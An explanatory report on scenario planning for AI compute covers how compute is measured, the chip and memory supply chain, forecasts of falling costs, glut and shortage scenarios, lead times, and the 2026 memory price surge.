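# Scenario planning for AI compute: cheaper supply, shortages and unequal access

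## What a compute scenario is, and where compute stands at the end of 2026

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they do with it. It comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains large public databases on AI hardware. Nobody knows what compute will cost in 2030, how much of it there will be or who will have it, but a firm that signs a long cloud contract or a government that plans a grid connection has to make assumptions about all three. In scenario planning, a method for making such choices, planners describe several possible futures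 and check how a decision would fare in each.

### What compute is for and how to count it

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is for building a model, through a long calculation in which it learns from data. Experiment compute is for the trials researchers run to find out what is worth building. Inference compute is for running the finished model, and the need for it grows as users ask more questions and hand over more tasks.

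The final training run uses a smaller share of a laboratory's compute than the public attention it gets would suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024 R&D took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments. So a chip shortage can slow a laboratory's research well before it prevents the laboratory from training its next model.

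AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents. A stock's H100-equivalent is the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would have the same total processing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers of eight binary digits, a format developers now use widely for both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak speeds come from specification sheets, and chips in use often fall short of them by different amounts.

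What a laboratory can do with AI depends on its methods as well as its hardware. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For example, a hypothetical laboratory that grows from 100,000 H100-equivalents this year to 250,000 next year has 2.5 times as much physical compute. If its researchers also find methods that reach the same result with a third of the calculation, algorithmic efficiency triples and effective compute grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times. The laboratory can then do what would have taken 750,000 H100-equivalents with the old methods. A rival that still has 100,000 because its chip deliveries fell through also triples its effective compute if it learns those methods. Physical compute is easier for outsiders to estimate than algorithmic efficiency, because company accounts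 and customs records contain evidence of chip purchases and shipments, whereas researchers have to infer efficiency from how models perform.

### From the lithography machine to the power supply

The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make nearly all of the world's AI processors, from designs by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The main exception is the Chinese company Huawei. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it relies on a separate manufacturing chain that Epoch AI describes as stuck at an older class of process (5–7 nanometres).

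The processor in an AI chip needs fast memory beside it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is the chip's most expensive component, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Much of the later argument about shortages relies on its prices and lead times. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both HBM and TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025. Because other industries use so little of either, buyers of AI chips cannot get many more chips by outbidding them, and suppliers have to build new capacity.

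Once the chips are packaged, manufacturers mount them on boards and build the boards into servers, which go into data-centre racks, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The operator also needs networking, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power equipment, a building, land and electricity. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre needs roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it.

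These stages take very different amounts of time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install delivered hardware, and it later cut that to weeks. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to operation at nearly full capacity. The slowest stage limits output over any period, so a surplus at another stage, such as chips in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection, adds no output until the slower stages catch up.

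### Forecasts, sensitivity tests and scenarios

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future that traces the effects of a cause through everything that depends on it. Planners use scenarios to test decisions, and a scenario need not be the most likely outcome. A forecast, by contrast, is a prediction of what will happen, preferably with a probability or a range, that anyone can score afterwards. A sensitivity test measures how far the result of a calculation moves when one input changes and the rest stay fixed.

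All of these appear in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the quantitative companion to a story about Europe's position in AI. The forecast has the world's AI compute growing from about 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. To check that figure, the project estimates what the world's EUV machines could produce by then. It runs a sensitivity test by changing only the share of EUV capacity used for AI chips. The result is 780 to 870 gigawatts if all of the capacity is used for them, and 390 to 430 if half is.

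In the default scenario, Europe's share of world AI compute is slightly above 5% in 2031. In the alternative, European governments adopt a much more ambitious policy and reach 15%. A sensitivity test could simply set the share to 15%, but a scenario also has to include a source for the extra chips. Since the supply chain already runs close to its maximum, the project assumes that the world total stays the same and that most of Europe's gain comes out of the American share, with a much smaller loss for China. That assumption is open to doubt, but because it is explicit, readers can see what else would have to change if it were wrong.

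This report compares its scenarios with a baseline in which current trends continue and announced plans go ahead. The following sections cover three departures from it. Loosening means compute becomes cheaper or more plentiful than in the baseline, whether through better chips, more factories or more efficient methods. Tightening means supply falls further behind demand, so buyers pay more, wait longer or go without. Uneven access means ownership, contracts or government rules determine who can use compute, even if total supply matches the baseline.

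These departures can occur together. In an analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI expects scarcity to raise the price of the most capable models, while ordinary users move to smaller, cheaper models that efficiency gains soon make as good as today's best. Supply would be tighter for the top models than for the rest, and access would depend on the customer's budget. A country under export controls can also be short of chips while the rest of the world has plenty.

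### The position at the end of 2026

Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025, but fewer were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million were in operation if chips go into service one quarter after their sale, and about 12 million if the lag is two quarters. Nearly all public figures of this kind come from Epoch AI, which derives them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, and errors in those estimates would also affect its ownership figures.

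The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it grew about sixfold in 2023. That surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and came largely from the new H100, so the drop since then is partly the end of an exceptional year. There is some sign that growth is still slowing, but Epoch AI finds it statistically insignificant and notes that the data may have caught a lull between chip generations. By its fiscal quarter ending in July, Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin. Single suppliers can also move the total. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments from one quarter to the next in 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That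 is a tenth of all the computing power the world had bought by the end of 2025.

This growth rate describes sales, but planners usually care about the total stock of compute. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and bought 60 of them in the past year, the proportion that steady 2.5-fold growth produces. If sales keep growing at that rate, buyers add 150 units in the next year and the stock reaches 250. If sales stay at 60, the stock still reaches 160. Even a severe tightening would leave the world with considerably more compute each year, though far less than its largest users need for their plans.

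Capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, has grown faster than processing speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with an index of each chip's inference performance and found that capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Both figures count all chips sold to date. They differ because a model writes its output piece by piece, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each piece. Memory speed and the links between chips can therefore matter more than arithmetic, and newer chips have greatly improved both. A company that mainly serves agents is thus less constrained than its compute in H100-equivalents suggests. However, Li's figure covers a single year, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

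Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, which measures it in H100-equivalents. Hyperscalers are technology companies that run very large data centres for their own services, for cloud customers or for both. These shares count rented chips under their owner, not the company using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The hyperscalers use much of theirs to serve cloud customers or to choose which advertisements and posts to show users. Use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceX's AI division) add up to about 6.1 million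 H100-equivalents in December 2025, under 40% of the 16 million then probably running.

The third distribution is geographic. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Melito and Juniewicz use customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. These shares count hardware by location, so China's share excludes any servers that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, and the US share excludes an American cloud company's data centres in Europe.

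China's share of compute also depends heavily on the unit. Europe 2031, using Epoch AI's ownership data, puts it at about 5% in H100-equivalents and 11.5% in gigawatts. The share is higher in gigawatts because they measure the electricity chips draw, and the chips available to Chinese buyers do less computation per watt. The following figures use the specifications in Epoch AI's chip data.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Rated power (watts) | H100-equivalents per kilowatt |
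|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | 1.43 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 700 | 1.10 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 400 | 0.88 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 400 | 0.37 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export controls, and it went mostly to China. American buyers have moved on from the H100 to chips that deliver even more computing per watt. Whole data centres differ in the same way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI had about 920 per megawatt at the end of 2025, even though its power figure covers entire data centres and Huawei's leaves out cooling.

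Another reason the 5% is probably too low is that the ownership data omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to 5% of 20 million raises the share to about 8%, which is much closer to the 10% in the location data.

Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts because governments have to plan power grids, and because it mainly compares Europe and the United States, which use the same hardware. The H100-equivalent is a better unit for assessing what Chinese laboratories can train or serve, and gigawatts would make their share look about twice as large.

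## The case that compute will become cheaper faster than planned

The cost of an AI task is the hourly price of renting a chip multiplied by the number of chip-hours the task takes. These can move in opposite directions. In 2026, chips became more expensive to rent as memory ran short, while the lowest cost of reaching a given test score kept falling. If the rent rises from $2.00 to $2.50 an hour and a task goes from four chip-hours to one, the task's cost falls from $8.00 to $2.50, although someone looking only at rental prices would see a 25% increase.

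Several developments could make compute cheaper faster than planned. Better chips do more work per hour, better methods need fewer chip-hours, and a glut of computing capacity would lower the hourly rent. Competition between AI companies can also lower the prices customers pay, even if the underlying cost stays the same.

### Better chips and better methods

The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, according to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a similar rate for AI chips, whose operations per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Built-in support for less precise arithmetic increased operations per dollar by up to another factor of ten. Chip designers cannot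 repeat that gain many times, because numbers eventually have too few digits to be useful.

Hardware improvement is the steadiest but slowest of these trends. Customers benefit only if sellers pass the gains on, and in a shortage sellers can keep much of them as profit.

Methods have improved faster. To measure by how much, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to put models from different years on one scale. Most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single capability number to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores about 50%. They then related capability *C* to the number of calculations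 in training, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family use the same methods and differ only in scale. The average estimate of *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

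The formula makes the central estimate look much more certain than it is. Each family has only four models, and the result depends heavily on which one supplies *k*. The yearly gain is fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. They also assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they did not have the data to check. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls faster, with a median of 16 times a year and a mean of nearly 60. That analysis leaves out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown. If some of them reached a level earlier and with less compute than the models in the data, the true decline is slower.

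A planner can reasonably assume that better methods will raise efficiency three- to sixfold a year, though the actual rate could be well above or below that range. If researchers need more and more compute to find these gains, a chip shortage would slow them too.

### What customers pay for a fixed level of performance

Most organisations pay to use large models rather than train them, so the price of a given level of performance matters more to them than the cost of training. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, that this price has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman chooses a score on a benchmark, finds the cheapest model and settings that reach it at each date, and tracks that minimum price over time. The five benchmarks used cover mathematics, science and games of skill.

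*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning model, released by OpenAI in January 2025, that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. The price fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is far steeper than the average. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics.

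The rate of price decline also depends on how long a level of performance has been available. It starts at about 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early decline comes from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computing. A firm budgeting for a task that models have been able to do for two years should use the lower rate.

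A second study, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), found a far slower decline. It combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale similar to that of Ho and colleagues, and estimated that list prices at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026. Other treatments of measurement error and choices of benchmark gave 29% to 59%. Nearly all of the fall came in steps, when new models entered the market, and these prices did not fall between January and July 2026.

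Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones that few cost-conscious customers would choose. Zhu's index also tracks the price of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and a model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer is cheaper to use at the same token price. Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task had fallen. But the task-cost figures rely on token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026, applied to all earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in the Epoch AI data. Zhu acknowledges that they cannot be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

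Zhu's most useful result for planning may be that the posted price of the same model fell only about 7% a year, which is the rate for customers who never switch. To get anything like Roodman's rate, a firm has to test new models on its own work every few months and switch when a cheaper one is good enough. A firm that has built its systems around a single model, or that always buys its supplier's newest, should expect much smaller savings per token.

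### What a fourfold yearly fall would do

Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains from hardware (1.5 times) and from methods for running models (3 times) to get a combined rate of 4.5 times a year, which they round down to 4. They leave out growth in spending because they are estimating the cost of one fixed workload. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 billion ÷ 4⁶, or about $250,000, in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

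Because the fall compounds, small differences in the yearly rate soon lead to large differences in cost. The table applies several of the rates above to the same workload.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Cost after 2 years | Cost after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Hardware alone | $444 million | $88 million |
| 1.7-fold | List prices at constant capability (Zhu) | $361 million | $47 million |
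| 4-fold | Hardware and methods (Genewein and colleagues) | $63 million | $244,000 |
| 4.7-fold | Cheapest model, two years after a level is first reached (Roodman and Bye) | $45 million | $93,000 |

The last two rates are close although one comes from trends in technology and the other from prices. That is some reason to take a fourfold annual fall seriously for established tasks. However, nobody has observed that rate for six years in a row, and the longest price series covers about five. The difference between the lower and higher rates changes the cost of a workload about sixfold over a two-year budget. Over six years, it determines whether an organisation of modest means can afford the workload.

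### How the gains divide between large and small buyers

Cheaper compute helps everyone who uses it, but in different ways. Pilz and colleagues use two functions to relate a developer's investment to performance. An investment *i* buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ depends on the hardware available. That budget yields performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ depends on methods, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Progress in hardware or methods raises the performance that a given sum buys.

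Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper compute. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more organisations can afford it. The performance effect is that the same spending buys more performance. The largest investors benefit from this too, and reach new capabilities first.

If an AI ability takes $4 billion of training compute today and the cost falls fourfold a year, an organisation with a fixed budget of $1 billion can afford it after one year. An organisation with $65 million can afford it after three years, when it costs $62.5 million, and one with $1 million can afford it after six, when it costs just under $1 million. But after three years, the largest organisation's budget buys training that would cost $64 billion today, 16 times what the ability required. The middle organisation reaches that level after five years, so although it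 can do far more than when it started, it is still two years behind the largest.

If budgets stay fixed, the delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio between them divided by the logarithm of the factor by which costs fall each year. Here that is ln(15.4) ÷ ln(4), or about two years. If costs only halved each year, the delay would be nearly four years. Smaller organisations therefore reach any given level of ability sooner when costs fall faster, even if the ratio of budgets stays the same.

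Real budgets are not fixed. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors. If the largest organisation in the example doubled its budget every year while the others kept theirs the same, the middle one's delay would grow by half a year every year. Leading laboratories also now keep many of their new methods secret, whereas the model assumes that everyone learns them at the same time. Some of these laboratories have their own chips too. However, small organisations can rent the best models or download open-weight ones, after some delay, without paying for training.

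The value of the leader's advantage depends on the task. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further progress there is of little use. Where performance has such a ceiling, the access effect is stronger and smaller competitors catch up. In algorithmic trading or litigation, a slightly better model may capture most of the gains because the customer is paying to beat someone else.

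### How cheaper compute can lower profits

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) shows that a firm that builds products on someone else's AI model can be worse off when compute gets cheaper. The paper's economic model has one provider of a large AI model and two competing firms, such as two sellers of AI legal assistants. Each firm pays the provider to fine-tune the AI model (train it further on the firm's own data) and to run it whenever a customer asks a question.

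If firm *i* uses *V*ᵢ units of data, its product has quality *q*ᵢ = α + *V*ᵢ, where α is the quality of the original model. Demand for the product is

*d*ᵢ = 1 − *p*ᵢ − θₚ(*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ) + *q*ᵢ + θ_q(*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ)

Customers respond to the firm's own price and quality, and also to how these compare with those of its rival, firm *j*. The larger θₚ and θ_q are, the more readily they switch over price or quality. The firm's profit is

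πᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − *p*_I)*d*ᵢ − *p*_F*V*ᵢ − *c*_V*V*ᵢ²

where *p*_I is the provider's charge for running the model, *p*_F its charge for fine-tuning per unit of data, and *c*_V determines the firm's cost of preparing data. The provider collects both charges and bears a compute cost of *c*_F*V*ᵢ² for each firm. It sets its charges first. The firms then choose how much data to use, and finally set their prices.

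When *c*_F falls, the provider lowers its fine-tuning charge. Each firm then fine-tunes more, partly to take customers from the other. Because both do this, neither gains on its rival, and both spend more on data and fine-tuning. Their better products also bring in more customers, which can lead the provider to charge more for running the model. Qian and colleagues prove that a fall in compute costs reduces the firms' profits while those costs are above a certain threshold, and raises profits once costs are below it. The provider and the consumers gain in both cases.

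The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. The following values, in arbitrary units, solve the model with α = 0 and *c*_V = θₚ = θ_q = 1.

| Compute cost coefficient (*c*_F) | Data used by each firm | Profit of each firm | Provider's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0533 | 0.352 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.0520 | 0.372 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.0536 | 0.421 | 0.177 |

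As the coefficient falls from 10 to 4, each firm uses twice as much data and earns about 2.5% less. At 1, the firms earn slightly more than they did at 10, and the provider's profit is a fifth higher. With these settings, the firms earn least at a coefficient of about 2.7, which is 7% less than they would earn if compute were too expensive for any fine-tuning. If customers hardly compare quality (θ_q near zero), that loss shrinks to a small fraction of 1%.

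So the result depends mainly on the firms competing over quality and the provider having no competitors. With several providers, or an open-weight model the firms could run themselves, competition would limit how much of the gain a provider could keep. The economic model also assumes that the provider pays nothing to run the finished product, so "cheaper compute" here means only cheaper fine-tuning. For many firms, running the product is the larger expense, and a fall in that cost could help them directly. The economic model does show that a firm should not count the whole fall in compute costs as profit when its competitors' costs will fall by the same amount.

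### Why cheaper use may not mean a smaller bill

Total spending on compute can rise even when the price of a task falls sharply. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's analysis of cost per task, expects this for AI and calls it an instance of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If the price of a task falls fourfold and people run three times as many tasks, spending drops by a quarter, but if they run ten times as many, it rises to 2.5 times its original level.

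AI companies so far look like the second case. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. This figure covers research and training as well as serving customers, so it does not isolate the response to lower prices, but it does show that efficiency gains have not reduced the company's demand for chips.

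Savings may also go towards harder tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that recent training methods improve models largely by making them produce longer outputs. If a model needs thousands of steps to solve a new kind of problem, those steps add to the cost of every use, whereas a company can spread the cost of training over all its customers. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast, so an expensive new ability does not stay expensive for long. Genewein and colleagues accept that larger models could absorb much of the gain, especially in fields such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders would both use more compute.

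Both sides can be right because they are describing different kinds of spending. An insurer that uses AI to sort a stable number of claims can keep most of the savings once a model is good enough for the task. A software company whose customers expect the best available model will probably spend more each year, and a laboratory competing to build that model certainly will. Rebound therefore weakens the argument that total demand for chips will be lower, but the argument that established tasks will become cheaper is mostly unaffected.

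### How overbuilding could produce a glut

A strong rebound in demand and a glut of compute are unlikely to occur together. The world's stock of compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If better methods also triple what each chip can do each year, users have to find 7.5 times as much work every year to keep the chips busy. If they found only five times as much, a third of the capacity would be idle. Data centres take years to plan and build, so their owners could not easily reverse an expansion.

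In the October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart reports Li's estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could support 30 to 170 million agents running on frontier models at the same time. Those agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion, or 7 to 40 cents per agent-hour if divided among that many agents running all year. The comparison is rough, because many of those chips will be used for training and research and other companies also earn money from AI. But it suggests that demand has to grow a lot if owners are to fill this capacity at prices much above a few tens of cents per agent-hour.

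Rental prices in a glut depend partly on how owners paid for their chips. CoreWeave and other specialised cloud companies have relied heavily on debt. A hypothetical company might pay $40,000 per chip, including the server and a share of the building, and borrow $32,000 of that at 10% over five years. It would owe about $8,400 a year per chip. If customers rent the chip for 7,000 hours a year and running costs are 30 cents an hour, the company needs about $1.50 an hour to cover those costs and pay its lenders. At a market price of $1.00, it would have $4,900 a year left after running costs, which is not enough to pay them.

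The chip would stay on the market even after its owner failed. Each hour of use would still bring in 70 cents more than the chip costs to run, so the lenders would rather sell it than scrap it. A buyer who got it for $12,000 would recover the money in about two and a half years at the same $1.00 rent that bankrupted the first owner. Bankruptcies could therefore prolong low prices, though not below the cost of power and operation. Long contracts would protect a cloud company from low prices for a while, provided its customers could afford to honour them.

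Hyperscalers have more room because they can pay for data centres from the cash their other businesses generate. Capital spending as a share of operating cash flow shows how much room is left. A company with $100 billion of cash flow and $80 billion of capital spending needs no outside money. If spending then grows 50% a year and cash flow 20%, both reach $120 billion after one year, and after two the company is short by $36 billion. Its expansion then depends on lenders, shareholders or cash reserves. It can still avoid a fire sale by using idle chips for its own services, and it is more likely to respond to weak demand by cutting new orders. That would lower chipmakers' sales quickly but do little to reduce the computing capacity already installed.

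Rising rental prices for compute in 2026 suggest that there is no general glut now, but the shortage behind them may help cause one later. When chips are scarce, buyers order early and in larger quantities than they need, and suppliers build capacity to match those orders. If much of that capacity comes into service just as demand slows, the surplus will be larger than if there had been no shortage.

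## The case that supply shortages will slow growth in compute

People who expect tighter supply argue that building times alone will slow growth in compute, even if demand keeps rising and nothing interrupts production. For years, a laboratory that wanted more compute could rent or buy chips that factories were already making. Much larger increases require new data centres, then power plants, then chip factories, and these take years to build. The memory shortage of 2026 is an early example of demand growing faster than factories can expand.

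### Building times and the trillion-dollar cluster

In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimates how long a laboratory has to wait for compute at different scales of investment, measured roughly from the decision to invest until the hardware is in use.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
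| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies can supply hundreds of chips within days. Buying tens of thousands means negotiating and waiting for delivery, and Meta waited six months for 10,000 of an earlier Nvidia model. Upgrading a factory requires equipment, mostly from ASML, that takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new factory takes about three years to build, as at TSMC's site in Arizona, plus time for permits and preparation. The wait grows by four to five years over the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion in spending, so Epoch AI's rule is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

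Long waits slow growth because investors want to see returns before they commit much more money. The second phase of Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousand times as much hardware would cost around $10 trillion, and nobody knows whether it would be profitable. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps instead, and they cannot judge each step until it is built and in use.

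OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made its estimate, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars after 5.3 years, around 2030. Epoch AI finds that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A simple calculation comes close to that result. Suppose each 2.2-fold step takes one year plus whatever extra lead time has built up since the start. One such step is about a third of a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34), so if a tenfold increase adds *a* years, the time needed for *n* steps is

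*T* = *n* + ½ × 0.34*a* × *n*²

With *n* = 5.3 and *a* = 1, the total is 5.3 + 4.9, or about ten years. Because the delay grows with the square of *n*, it is only about eight months after two steps. Lead times therefore hardly affect a two-year budget but greatly affect plans that run into the 2030s.

The delay also depends directly on *a*, which Epoch AI is uncertain about. The essay puts it at about a year, but later says that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase. Growth of eight months would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by 3.2 years, while growth of four months would delay it by 1.6 years, to about 2032.

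Epoch AI gives other reasons to doubt that growth will slow. Builders finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although one to two years is typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Better ways of predicting what a model will earn would let investors commit money before they see it in use. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, because it does not think these measures can shorten lead times enough. The slowdown would affect a laboratory's total compute first, because the laboratory could keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by taking chips from other work.

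The roughly steady growth in chip sales since 2024 does not yet confirm or refute the argument, because the model predicts little delay in its first two years.

### How much the lithography machines can make

Europe 2031 checks its forecast against a ceiling set by the supply of EUV machines. Drawing on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, it assumes the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031. Phones, PCs and other products also need them, so Europe 2031 takes half of the machines' output from 2026 onwards, 390 to 430 gigawatts, as a conservative upper limit for AI.

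The project's forecast stays within that limit. Growth from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031 would require about two-fifths of all EUV output over the period.

Recent growth rates could not continue under this ceiling. If the stock kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would rise from 30 gigawatts to about 1,550 in five years, far more than the machines could supply even if they made only AI chips. Europe 2031 projects that yearly growth will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. For example, growth factors of 2.2, 1.9, 1.65, 1.4 and 1.25 would take the stock from 30 gigawatts to about 360. From 2028 on, the world would add 70 to 80 gigawatts a year, more than twice the entire stock at the start of 2026, even as percentage growth kept falling.

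The ceiling could be higher, because AI companies can often outbid phone makers for factory capacity. With a 70% share, the limit would be about 550 to 610 gigawatts. Computing also grows faster than gigawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt. If work per watt rose 1.3-fold a year, 1.25-fold annual growth in gigawatts would mean about 1.6-fold growth in computing. But memory and advanced packaging could hold output well below what the EUV machines allow.

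### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory is already holding output back. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, so it competes for factory capacity with the DRAM used as working memory in phones, PCs and ordinary servers. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was just under $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4% in the quarter (Counterpoint Research, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, November 2026). The contract price of one 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

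PC Gamer reported that the market research firm TrendForce had forecast 23% growth in memory supply and 35% growth in demand for 2026. Even if shipments grew by that 23% in a year, the revenue figures would imply a 3.8-fold rise in the average price. Production therefore responded little to the rise in prices, which economists call low supply elasticity.

Contract prices for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, rose most steeply in the first quarter of 2026, by 93% to 98%, according to DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce expected prices to rise a further 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, then faster again in early 2027.

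HBM is becoming more expensive too. Counterpoint expects the price of HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, to rise towards $4 per gigabit. Each chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems carries about 288 gigabytes of HBM, or 2,304 gigabits. At $4 per gigabit, that much memory would cost about $9,200, and each additional dollar per gigabit would add about $2,300 to the cost of the chip.

HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because revenue from conventional memory grew faster than revenue from HBM. AI agents cause part of the demand for conventional memory, since they run much of their work on ordinary servers. Conventional DRAM now earns such high margins that memory makers have less reason than before to switch production lines to HBM, which makes the HBM shortage harder to solve.

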